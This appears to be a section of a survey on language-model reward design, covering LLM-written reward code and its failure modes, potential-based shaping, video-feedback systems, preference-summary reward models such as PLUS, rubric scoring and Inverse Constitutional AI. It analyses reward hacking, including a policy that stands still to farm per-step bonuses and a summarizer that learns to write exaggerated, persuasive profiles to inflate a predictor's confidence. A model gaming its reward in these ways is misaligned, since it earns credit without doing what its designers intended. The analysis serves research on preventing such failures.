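Yu and colleagues first simulated human feedback by using a hidden task score to pick the videos. They compared this with older methods that train a reward model from preference pairs, and with a version that generated 30 reward functions without feedback. The table also includes their trials with real people on these five tasks. Higher scores are better, and each is the best of five runs.

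| Task | Best older method, 15,000 comparisons | Code, no feedback | ICPL, simulated person | ICPL, real people | Eureka, given the task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 | 9.06 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 | 11.53 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 | 25.25 |

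Yu and colleagues correctly conclude that their method needs at least 30 times fewer comparisons than the older methods, but most of the advantage comes from GPT-4's training. On all five tasks, GPT-4's code beat the older methods before anyone had expressed a preference. The preferences then added a smaller gain, clearest for the Ant and the Shadow Hand.

The gain was smaller still with real people. Yu and colleagues report an improvement over code written without feedback on three of the five tasks, and the scores barely differ on the Humanoid and Allegro Hand. Only five volunteers took part, and they used GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback came from the older GPT-4, so some of the improvement may be due to the model.

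The most convincing trial was making a humanoid jump like a person, a task without a score. The reward functions often produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. In the first round, the volunteer chose a robot that tried to jump with both legs and failed, instead of one that got off the ground by pushing off with one leg. A score based on height would have eliminated the failed jump. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off. Of 20 other volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

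People can't judge every task from video. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it had obeyed. Volunteers also had to wait several hours between rounds while new policies trained, and they had no way to explain their choices.

### Two common failures in reward code

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why generated reward code goes wrong. The experiments used 13 simulated environments, and most of the main results are based on ten separate runs with different random seeds. Nine environments were small grid worlds in which the agent sees only nearby squares. In DoorKey, for example, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four involved robot arms and simulated running or hopping.

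In the grid worlds, the agent normally gets a reward only at the end, and it may never reach the end by chance. A common remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, write the shaping code. They briefly trained a policy with that code, gave the model the results and a diagnosis, and asked for a revision, up to three times. They then trained a new policy from scratch with the final code.

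They also examined 49 reward functions that had gone through revision and labeled the main fault in each:

- Reward flooding, in 23 functions, means paying the agent a little at every step, until the small payments outweigh the reward for finishing.
- Misunderstanding the environment, in 17 functions, includes treating action number 2 as a direction when it means "move forward," or reading a variable that doesn't exist.

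The other nine were mixed or unclear, and only one had bonuses that were simply too small. Misunderstandings were more common in the grid worlds, and flooding in the robot tasks. Since all 49 functions came from the revision process, these counts don't show how often first drafts fail. Code with a misread action number can still run without errors, which is one reason to test the checks themselves on deliberately altered code.

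### Reward flooding in numbers

One reward function for DoorKey on an 8×8 grid gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Another function gave a reward of 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door.

Suppose a reward function gives 0.02 for each step the agent holds the key and 1 for reaching the goal. For simplicity, assume the agent starts with the key. If it unlocks the door and reaches the goal in 50 steps, it earns 50 × 0.02 + 1 = 2. If it stands still for 300 steps, it earns 300 × 0.02 = 6. Reinforcement learning will therefore favor standing still. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

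Training usually discounts later rewards, which narrows the gap. But with the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Wang and colleagues used, standing still remains the better choice, worth about 1.90 compared with about 1.40 for finishing.

A reward designer can avoid the problem by paying for changes in the agent's situation instead of for the situation itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

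$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts and ends and how long it takes, so detours and loops can't add to it.

In the key example, let the potential be 0.2 while the agent holds the key, and 0 before it picks up the key and after it reaches the goal. This time the agent picks up the key on its first step. With γ = 0.99, picking it up earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198. Each further step with the key gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002, so waiting now slightly reduces the total reward. Reaching the goal subtracts 0.2, and the discounted bonuses sum to zero over the whole episode. Finishing in 50 steps is worth about 0.61, all of it from the goal, while standing still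 for 300 steps is worth about 0.01. The bonus still helps the agent learn because it arrives as soon as the agent picks up the key, long before the agent first reaches the goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. Skalse and colleagues later described the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies unchanged. But these guarantees only concern which policies are optimal under the original reward. If that reward misses what the person wanted, potential-based shaping will preserve the mistake.

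Language models rarely write bonuses in this exact form. They often write one-time bonuses, such as 0.2 for the first time the agent picks up the key, which Wang and colleagues describe as a rough approximation. Because the agent can collect each bonus only once, it earns nothing extra by waiting. Wang and colleagues asked the model for one-time bonuses and warned it against continuous ones, but it sometimes wrote continuous ones anyway. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that every term a designer adds to help the policy learn also gives it something new to exploit.

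### Diagnosis or just another try?

Revision made a large difference in some environments and none in others. The table shows how often agents succeeded in the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds.

| Environment | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
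| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 64.3% | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

In FourRooms, every kind of reward shaping performed worse than no shaping, and on the easy version of DoorKey, the first drafts of the reward function lowered performance. Two of the hardest grid worlds stayed below 1% whatever the reward. Individual KeyCorridor runs varied widely around the average. At least half did almost perfectly, but one reached only 19% and another 50%.

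On the larger DoorKey grid, much of the variation in success comes from luck in the first reward function generated. Wang and colleagues trained five policies on each of five generated functions and found that the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation (confidence interval 66% to 100%). A second attempt might therefore help just by giving the model another chance to produce a good function, so they ran several controls to check.

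| What the model or the training received | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| First draft only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First draft, trained for as many episodes as the full method | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Revision with the success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three independent drafts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Revision with those numbers and a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
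| Revision with the numbers, the list and a specific diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Asking for an improvement without naming any mistakes did little for DoorKey and seems to have hurt on KeyCorridor. The fixed list of common mistakes, which included warnings about per-step bonuses and action numbers, accounts for much of the gain. The specific diagnosis has the highest averages, but with ten seeds, its leads over the fixed list and over picking the best of three drafts could be chance. The experiments show that telling the model about common mistakes helps, but they don't settle whether identifying the mistake it made helps further.

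Some of the diagnoses were wrong. The system warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, but an agent that is learning slowly can also meet both conditions. In a smaller test with three seeds, removing this warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

The same warning caused more trouble in HalfCheetah and Hopper, where a simulated robot has to run or hop. These tasks have no finish line, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the average reward was around 2,000. The system warned of reward hacking every time, and the model removed parts of the reward that were working. On HalfCheetah, the revised rewards scored 2,040, compared with 2,190 for first drafts. On Hopper, they scored 525, compared with 882 for the simulator's standard reward with the same amount of training. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning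 with one that tracks whether the score is rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve results in either task.

A revision can succeed for reasons other than the ones researchers give. In one DoorKey run, three revisions took the agent from 29% success in a short trial to 99% after full training. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to new code that tracks how far the agent has moved across the grid, which they say guides exploration. The final function records that distance but adds no reward for it. The improvement must have come from the other changes, such as removing the bonus for holding the key, or from chance.

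### What a success rate leaves out

Most of the results so far measure how often a policy completed its task. This works well for finding a key, but many instructions also concern how the task should be done. Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and by their own judgment it succeeded in 98% of trials. The instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should be. A user who watched the result asked for the torso to face the other way, and the system rewrote the reward to match. They also point out that a robot can open a cabinet by pulling the handle or the edge of the door, and both would count as success even though only one is gentle on the cabinet.

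*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz et al., 2026) deals with instructions about the order of subtasks and how to do them. In its Rescue World, an agent delivers supplies. The user wants it to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid danger zones while carrying anything. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state and action. If neither shows what the agent delivered last, the function must give the same score whether the agent follows the ordering rule or breaks it.

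The language model, GPT-4o, writes two reward functions. The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s after the previous subtask o⁻, and can reward sticking to one type of supply. The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) scores each action a during that subtask, and can penalize entering danger zones during a delivery.

Among policies that completed the task in Rescue World, 69% of those trained with two functions followed both instructions perfectly, compared with 12.5% of those trained with one. In a cooking task, 93% of the two-function policies chopped the vegetables in the requested order, compared with 10% of the single-function policies. A single function could have expressed that order, but GPT-4o wrote it correctly only once. Agents trained without instructions also finished the tasks, but none followed the instructions in full. Thirty online participants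 who watched videos also rated the two-function agents higher for following the required order.

The method needs a list of subtasks in advance. In these experiments, the researchers had also sorted the instructions into high-level and low-level ones, while the single-function version received them as one combined description. Some of the advantage may come from this sorting, which a user who speaks in ordinary sentences won't have done.

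Style of movement is harder to put into a formula. Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, give the example of a robot dog that should trot but drags itself along by its front legs, earning plenty of reward for moving forward. In their system, a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, watches videos of each trained policy and describes what is wrong. The system also records every reward function it has tried, with the results, so that the model writing the code can return to an earlier version when a change makes things worse. Eureka, by contrast, carries forward only the best function from each round.

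Both additions seem to improve accuracy. On three tasks with unusual gaits, it averaged 51% for the full system, 11% without the record, and 2% without the record or the video feedback. But no person takes part in the search after the user writes the original sentence. A language model expands that sentence into a longer specification, and the video model compares the robot's movement with that specification, so two more interpretations come between the user's request and the code.

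The measures used to judge the results also gave conflicting results. For a robot told to crawl sideways like a crab, ROOT scored 48% and Text2Reward 65% on a measure based on foot contacts, yet people who watched the videos preferred ROOT to the other methods overall. A panel of video models rated a competing method's trot 3.94 out of 5, though it scored 0% on a measure combining survival, speed, smoothness and foot contacts. Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons across the three gaits they judged, so their preference was slight at the low end.

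## Written summaries of what one person wants

Reward code, like a reward model trained on everyone's choices, gives a behavior the same score no matter who asked for it. This is a problem when people want opposite things. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), user A prefers a formal answer and user B prefers a casual one. A shared reward model gives both answers about the same score, which helps neither user.

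A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula fits one pair of scores to everyone's choices. If 70 out of 100 users pick the formal answer, that answer scores about 0.85 higher, and a policy trained on those scores will write formally for all 100. More data won't help, because the users really do disagree, and their disagreement won't average out as errors would.

A reward model can do better if it also reads something about the user. If z stands for that text, the reward for a response s becomes r(s | z), and the formula becomes

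$$P(s_A \succ s_B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(s_A \mid z) - r(s_B \mid z)\big) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, written more compactly. The formal answer can score 3 points higher than the casual one when z is "prefers formal writing" and 3 points lower when z is "prefers casual writing." The model then gives each user's actual choice a probability of 95%.

Using a person's past conversations as z may make a reward model less accurate. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found this when raw user histories were added to ordinary reward models. Other methods compress the history into a list of numbers that nobody can read. A preference summary is a compromise, short enough for a small model to use and written in words that the user could check.

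### How PLUS trains a summarizer

Any language model can write a preference summary on request, but it may pick the wrong details. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives an example with simulated users who care only whether an answer is about cats or dogs. An untrained summarizer wrote that one of them liked "affectionate and playful qualities in pets," which fits both animals.

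Their method, PLUS, trains the summarizer by testing whether its summaries help predict what people choose. It repeats these steps:

1. The summarizer reads a few of a user's past choices, c, and writes a summary z of under 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset.
2. The reward model reads z and scores two responses from another conversation, of which the user chose s_A over s_B.
3. The summarizer receives a reward that depends on how much probability these scores give to the user's actual choice, and reinforcement learning adjusts it.
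4. The summarizer stays fixed while the reward model trains on the same choices and summaries.

Both models work toward the same objective, which is to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s_A \mid z) - r_\phi(s_B \mid z)\big)\Big], \qquad z \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$$

where φ stands for the weights of the reward model and θ for those of the summarizer π. The reward model can learn from this directly. The summarizer can't, because nobody has written a correct summary for it to copy and a half-written summary can't be tested. It therefore gets a reward of zero for every token except the last, when it receives

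$$R = \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(s_A \mid z) - r_\phi(s_B \mid z)\big)$$

Suppose a user picked a short business summary that states the risks over a long one that omits them. If the preference summary is "wants short summaries that state the risks," the reward model might score the chosen text 2 and the other 0, which gives the summarizer a reward of log σ(2), or −0.13. If it is "likes clear and helpful writing," the scores might be 1.1 and 1.0, for a reward of −0.64. Training makes the summarizer more likely to write preference summaries like the first. As these improve, the reward model learns to rely on them more, which gives the summarizer clearer feedback.

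### Results with simulated and real users

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on three datasets. In Pets, half of the simulated users prefer to read about dogs and half about cats, and a harder version tests the trained models on users who prefer rabbits or birds. The second dataset uses UltraFeedback, a set of responses rated by AI. Each simulated user cares most about one quality, either helpfulness or honesty in one version, or any of four qualities in the other. The researchers kept only pairs of responses on which these users would disagree. The third dataset, PRISM, contains the choices of 1,500 real people from 75 countries, of whom the researchers used about 1,000.

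The table shows how often each method predicted the user's choice. The main tests used a reward model with half a billion parameters and a summarizer with 3 billion.

| What the reward model uses | Pets | Pets, new animals | UltraFeedback, 2 types | UltraFeedback, 4 types | PRISM, known users | PRISM, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 44.1% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 62.9% |
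| Nothing, but predicts a range of scores | 46.2% | 49.0% | 58.5% | 56.2% | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| A list of numbers for each user | 100% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 55.3% | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 100% | 72.5% | 59.6% | 57.3% | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary, untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 85.8% | 59.9% | 56.4% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary, PLUS | 99.8% | 93.7% | 69.4% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 59.7% |
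| The user's true or stated preference | 100% | 100% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS clearly works on the simulated users. With two types of UltraFeedback user, its summaries are as useful as a label giving the user's type, and training the summarizer adds almost ten points. PLUS does nearly as well (68.3%) when given only the responses a user liked, which is closer to what a chat product records. With four types, it closes only about half of the gap between the shared model and the true preference.

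The headline gain of 11% to 77% over a shared reward model comes from Pets and UltraFeedback. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 56.25% to 62.45% with a larger reward model counts as 11%. A shared model can only guess on Pets, so the gain there depends partly on luck. The accuracies in the table would give a gain of 126%.

For real people the gain is much smaller. PLUS raised accuracy on known PRISM users from 59.8% to 62.9% in a single training run. The test had about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly three points and the difference could be chance. On 308 new users, PLUS did worse than the shared model. The shared model also beat a reward model that was given the users' own ratings of what they value. Nam and colleagues explain that a shared model does well by predicting the majority's choice, and that PRISM is small given how varied its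 users are.

The 72% win rate comes from a different test, in which GPT-4o answered 906 new prompts from PRISM users, once with a PLUS summary of the user and once without. A reward model trained on users' stated preferences favored the answer written with the summary 72% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the figure was 69%. No person compared the answers, and this kind of reward model predicts new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time. Some answers also mention the user's preferences explicitly, as in "the importance you place on safety." This may raise their scores, since the reward model's input also includes the user's preference for safety.

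In another test, GPT-4o predicted which of two responses new users had actually chosen. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1% with the PLUS summaries, while GPT-4.1's stayed at 74.35%. The summaries may therefore help stronger models less, though both of these models are now old.

### Predicting a person and describing one

The summarizer's reward depends on its text only through the reward model's scores, so a false summary gets the same reward as a true one if both lead to the same scores. One PLUS summary from Pets describes a user who is interested in cats, "excluding topics related to dogs or human effects," although the simulated users have no preference about human effects. The false detail did not lower the summarizer's reward, because the reward model could still pick the response about cats.

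Training both models together could in principle lead them to use words in ways that don't match their ordinary meaning. If the reward model learned to treat "likes cats" as a sign of a dog lover, the summarizer would earn full reward for describing dog lovers that way. PLUS discourages this by penalizing the summarizer for drifting too far from the original language model. The summaries also improved GPT-4o's guesses even though GPT-4o was not part of the training, which suggests that they keep their ordinary meaning. *POPI* (2025), which also trains preference summaries by reinforcement learning, suggests limiting joint training so that other models can still use the summaries.

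A more realistic worry is that training rewards stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) includes an invented person named Derek Park, who teaches kindergarten, knits, lifts weights competitively and listens to death metal. Suppose a music app has seen only his messages about teaching and knitting, and 80% of users with similar messages choose quiet music over loud music. If the summary "dislikes loud music" leads to a prediction of 80%, it earns an average reward of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, across these users. The summary "taste in music unknown" leads to a prediction of 50% and earns −0.69. Training therefore favors the stereotype, although Derek would reject it.

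In Derek's case, a few more choices would expose the mistake. It is harder to catch a stereotype that fits everything a person has chosen so far. Imagine a finance director who always picks short business summaries that state the risks in plain words. Two preference summaries would predict these choices equally well:

- "Knows little about business and needs things kept simple."
- "Reads on a phone between meetings and checks the risks first."

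She would find the first summary insulting. But accuracy scores can't distinguish the summaries until she faces a choice for which they predict different answers, such as a choice between two drafts of the same length, one giving the cash-flow figures and the other explaining what cash flow is. Until then, a policy trained with the first summary would learn to explain things she already knows. A reward model may also give the summary little weight, which is why *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether predictions change when the preferences in a user's history are reversed.

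Training a summarizer to predict people's choices doesn't always favor stereotypes, because many stereotypes predict poorly. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that telling language models about people's demographics barely improved predictions of their privacy choices, although it cites research on other kinds of behavior where demographics did help. Training to predict can also make summaries more factual. In *RLPF*, Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) rewarded a summarizer when a frozen language model could use its summary to pick a user's next film, book or local business from four options. Another language model compared summaries from before and after training and judged the later ones more factual and more readable. However, this comparison doesn't show whether users would recognize themselves in the summaries.

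*Wiki-Talkie* (2026) used a language model to write profiles of people from their own user pages, without training it to predict anything. One of the researchers checked 50 profiles and found relevant, supported information in all of them, with some isolated factual errors. This check tested whether the profiles matched their sources, which prediction accuracy doesn't measure.

### Rewarding confidence

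The exact form of the prediction reward also affects what a summary contains. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to summarize LinkedIn members' profiles, searches and past job applications. A larger, frozen model read each summary along with a job posting and predicted whether the member had applied.

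One version of the reward was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Another version took the model's confidence into account:

$$R = (2y-1)\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

Here y is 1 if the member applied and 0 if not. With this reward, the summaries drew largely on members' recent activity and little on other sources. Arora and colleagues call this a "selection effect," in which the summarizer keeps the details that most increase confidence and drops subtler ones. In their example, the summarizer trained on correct predictions lists a system administrator's skills in Linux, Azure and network security. The output of the one trained on confidence reads more like an attempt to persuade the predicting model than a description of a person. It repeats that the member has a consistent interest in such jobs and ends by calling their relevance "extremely high."

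A language model graded the summaries, and people checked its grades. The confidence-based reward lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 84.7% and conciseness from 94% to 75%. Coverage, the share of sources reflected in the summary, barely changed (80.7% versus 80.1%), so the evidence that the summaries became narrower comes mostly from the researchers' reading of them.

The reward formula helps explain the sales pitch. Suppose a member has a 60% chance of applying for a job. A summary that leads the model to predict 60% gets an average reward of 0.08, while one that leads it to predict 95% gets 0.59. Exaggerating raises the average reward whenever the guess is more likely right than wrong. PLUS uses a different formula, under which the same exaggeration would lower the average reward from −0.67 to −1.23.

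PLUS should therefore be less prone to false confidence, but nothing prevents its summaries from leaving out preferences that are rarely relevant. If someone never wants to read graphic medical details and the subject comes up once in a thousand choices, including that preference in the summary hardly affects the average reward, however strongly the person feels about it.

The LinkedIn summarizer also fills gaps with guesses. Given a school employee's profile that listed only a current job and education, it wrote that the person was skilled in leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues see this as useful for members with sparse profiles, and it may well be, but such guesses can also bring stereotypes into a summary. Using the summaries to rank jobs raised applications by 1.2%, and twenty LinkedIn employees rated summaries of themselves an average of 4.05 out of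 5 for factual accuracy. These employees probably have fuller profiles than most members, so they are unlikely to have seen many such guesses.

### Asking people about their values

A system can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their choices. This should help, because *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models performed worse as simulated users expressed their preferences less directly.

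*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that interviews a person before it gives any rewards. The person names a value, such as respect, and the system shows them a few varied examples of an agent's behavior. They say whether each example is respectful and why. A language model then suggests features the person may be judging by and others to consider. The person responds to these suggestions and can revise their earlier answers.

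Next, the system looks for a new example that it finds hard to judge. For each candidate, the language model gives a probability p₁ that the person would call the behavior respectful and a probability p₀ that they would not. The system asks about the example with the highest uncertainty:

$$U = 1 - |p_1 - p_0|$$

U is 0.9 when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. Finally, the whole conversation goes into a prompt, and the language model uses it to give new behavior a reward of 1 or 0. Using the conversation itself avoids losing details in a summary.

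In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a small grid was respectful to its neighbors, who each owned an orchard. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in unavoidable accidents. All participants came from one university. After a conversation that lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average, each person labeled 50 scenarios, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the reward models.

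| Reward model | Respect, 21 people | Driving, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model, explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network, 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network, 30 labels from each person, pooled | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing gives 50%. The method in the second row is based on Kwon and colleagues' approach of giving a language model a few examples with explanations. Using the full conversation scored 9 percentage points higher than this method in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points higher in the second (4 to 27).

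The pooled network did no better than guessing on respect, even though it was trained on 630 labels. People had very different ideas of what respect means. The researchers counted 12 features participants used to judge it, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and whether it cleared garbage before taking apples. Only one pair of participants used the same set. People agreed more about driving, where the pooled network beat the interviews by 12 points. A network trained on one person's 30 labels also did well on driving. The interview may therefore not be worth the effort when there are more labels and a good numerical description of each scenario.

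### How the questions change the answers

The system's suggestions can lead people to rethink their opinions as well as express them. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account of the same studies, a person judges respect by whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The language model suggests also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples. In interviews afterward, several participants said that such suggestions had led them to rethink or change their definition of respect, while others kept their original views.

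This makes the 9-point gain harder to interpret. Participants labeled the test scenarios after the conversation, when the suggestions might already have changed their minds. The version without reflection used only what they had said before hearing the suggestions, so it may have captured their original views quite well and lost points because those views had changed. The driving study is some evidence against this explanation, because only one of its nine participants revised their answers and the full conversation still helped. But with so few people, the size of that gain is very uncertain.

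Blair and colleagues see the changes as a benefit. They draw on psychological research suggesting that people often form preferences while thinking about a new situation instead of recalling existing ones. On this view, someone who has never considered what respect means for an apple-picking agent has no complete definition to uncover, and a good question helps them form one. Surveys without discussion can also be uninformative. One PRISM participant rated six of eight qualities, including creativity, factuality and safety, at 100 out of 100, which gives a reward model little information about which to favor when two of those qualities conflict.

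Even so, the language model affects which considerations come up. If it suggests to everyone that respect might include picking up garbage, many people may change their definitions in the same way. Their reward models will then look personal but share an idea that came from the language model. Researchers could measure this effect by having people label scenarios before and after the conversation, and by giving different suggestions to randomly chosen groups. Neither study did so, and neither trained an agent with the resulting rewards.

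## Rubrics and principles extracted from many judgments

A preference summary covers one person, but developers often need a standard for everyone who uses a model. They can have a language model draft one from a large set of past judgments, either as a list of general principles for the whole dataset or as a rubric for each request.

### Scoring two summaries with a rubric

A rubric reward is a weighted sum of a judge's scores on the criteria. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use yes-or-no verdicts as the scores and divide the sum by W, the total of the positive weights:

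$$s(y) = \frac{w_1 v_1(y) + w_2 v_2(y) + \dots + w_m v_m(y)}{W}$$

Here v_k(y) is 1 if response y meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by W makes the highest possible score 1. The rubrics label each criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1.

Suppose the writing assistant produces two summaries of the business proposal, a short one that omits the risks and a long one that states them.

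| Criterion (invented example) | Weight | Short draft | Long draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main risks | 5 | No | Yes |
| Is at most 300 words long | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives the amount of money requested | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids jargon | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 7/12 = 0.58 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

Training on this rubric would favor the long draft. If the first two weights were swapped, the short draft would score higher, 0.75 to 0.50. The weights determine how much extra length a mention of risk justifies. In Rubricon, the language model that writes the criteria also chooses their labels.

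Some rubrics give negative weights to faults, such as inventing a figure. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead give a positive weight to avoiding each fault. Both versions rank responses to the same request in the same order.

A less obvious problem is that overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once. Adding "is concise" and "has no unnecessary detail" to the rubric above would count length three times. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. On about 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers, a GPT-4o judge reached 73.7% accuracy with this method, compared with 71.2% with equal weights and 72.6% with weights chosen by a language model.

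### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses by a list of principles that people wrote. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with preference pairs and look for a short list of principles that lets a model reproduce the choices:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

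The original choices are p_o, and p_M(c) are the choices that model M makes when its prompt contains the list c. The limit n on the number of principles was typically five. The search has five steps:

1. A language model sees one pair and the recorded choice, and proposes rules that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output." One of the two prompts asks for bad qualities, since people may reward those too.
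2. A program groups similar rules.
3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for one response, or marks the rule as irrelevant.
5. The program drops rules that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top n.

The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues picked principles at random instead, agreement on one dataset fell from 87% to 52%.

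They tried the method on four kinds of data: synthetic pairs that follow known rules, general human preferences from AlpacaEval, the choices of two individual Chatbot Arena users, and the choices of two groups in PRISM born in different regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the synthetic pairs and GPT-4o judged the rest. The table shows how often the models reproduced the recorded choices.

| Data | Pairs judged | No principles | Extracted principles |
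|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 30 | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary preferences | 30 | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, ordinary preferences reversed | 30 | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 65 | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% |
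| PRISM, group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The clearest success is with arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream, because the model had no way to guess them. The results on reversed data are less convincing, because flipping the model's usual answers on reversed AlpacaEval scores 72.3%, better than using the principles. On the original AlpacaEval choices, the model did slightly worse with the principles than without them.

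The evidence about individuals and groups is even weaker. Only the AlpacaEval rows use pairs that the model hadn't seen when it wrote the principles. For the two Chatbot Arena users, the gains are about one choice for one user and half a choice for the other. For group A, the researchers used only pairs in which someone had picked an answer from the model Mistral-7b, so a principle describing that model's style would do well whatever the person's reasons were.

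The lists may be more useful for finding problems in a dataset than for predicting choices. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 pairs. The rule to pick the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57% of choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and applied to nearly every pair. Few people would state that as a goal, but a reward model could easily learn it from this data. People may have chosen longer answers because they contained more of what they needed, rather than for their length. Quite different lists can also reproduce the same choices equally well.

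Newer models have not changed the results much. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, tested the method with six models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and the principles reproduced an average of 64.5% of choices. Rewriting weak principles raised this to 65.5%. They also point out that a list of principles doesn't specify what to do when two of them conflict. A language model that read the whole list and a majority vote of the same principles picked the same response only 73% of the time. Weights can settle such conflicts. A rubric for a single request can also be much more specific than a principle for a whole dataset.

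### Writing rubrics from winning and losing responses

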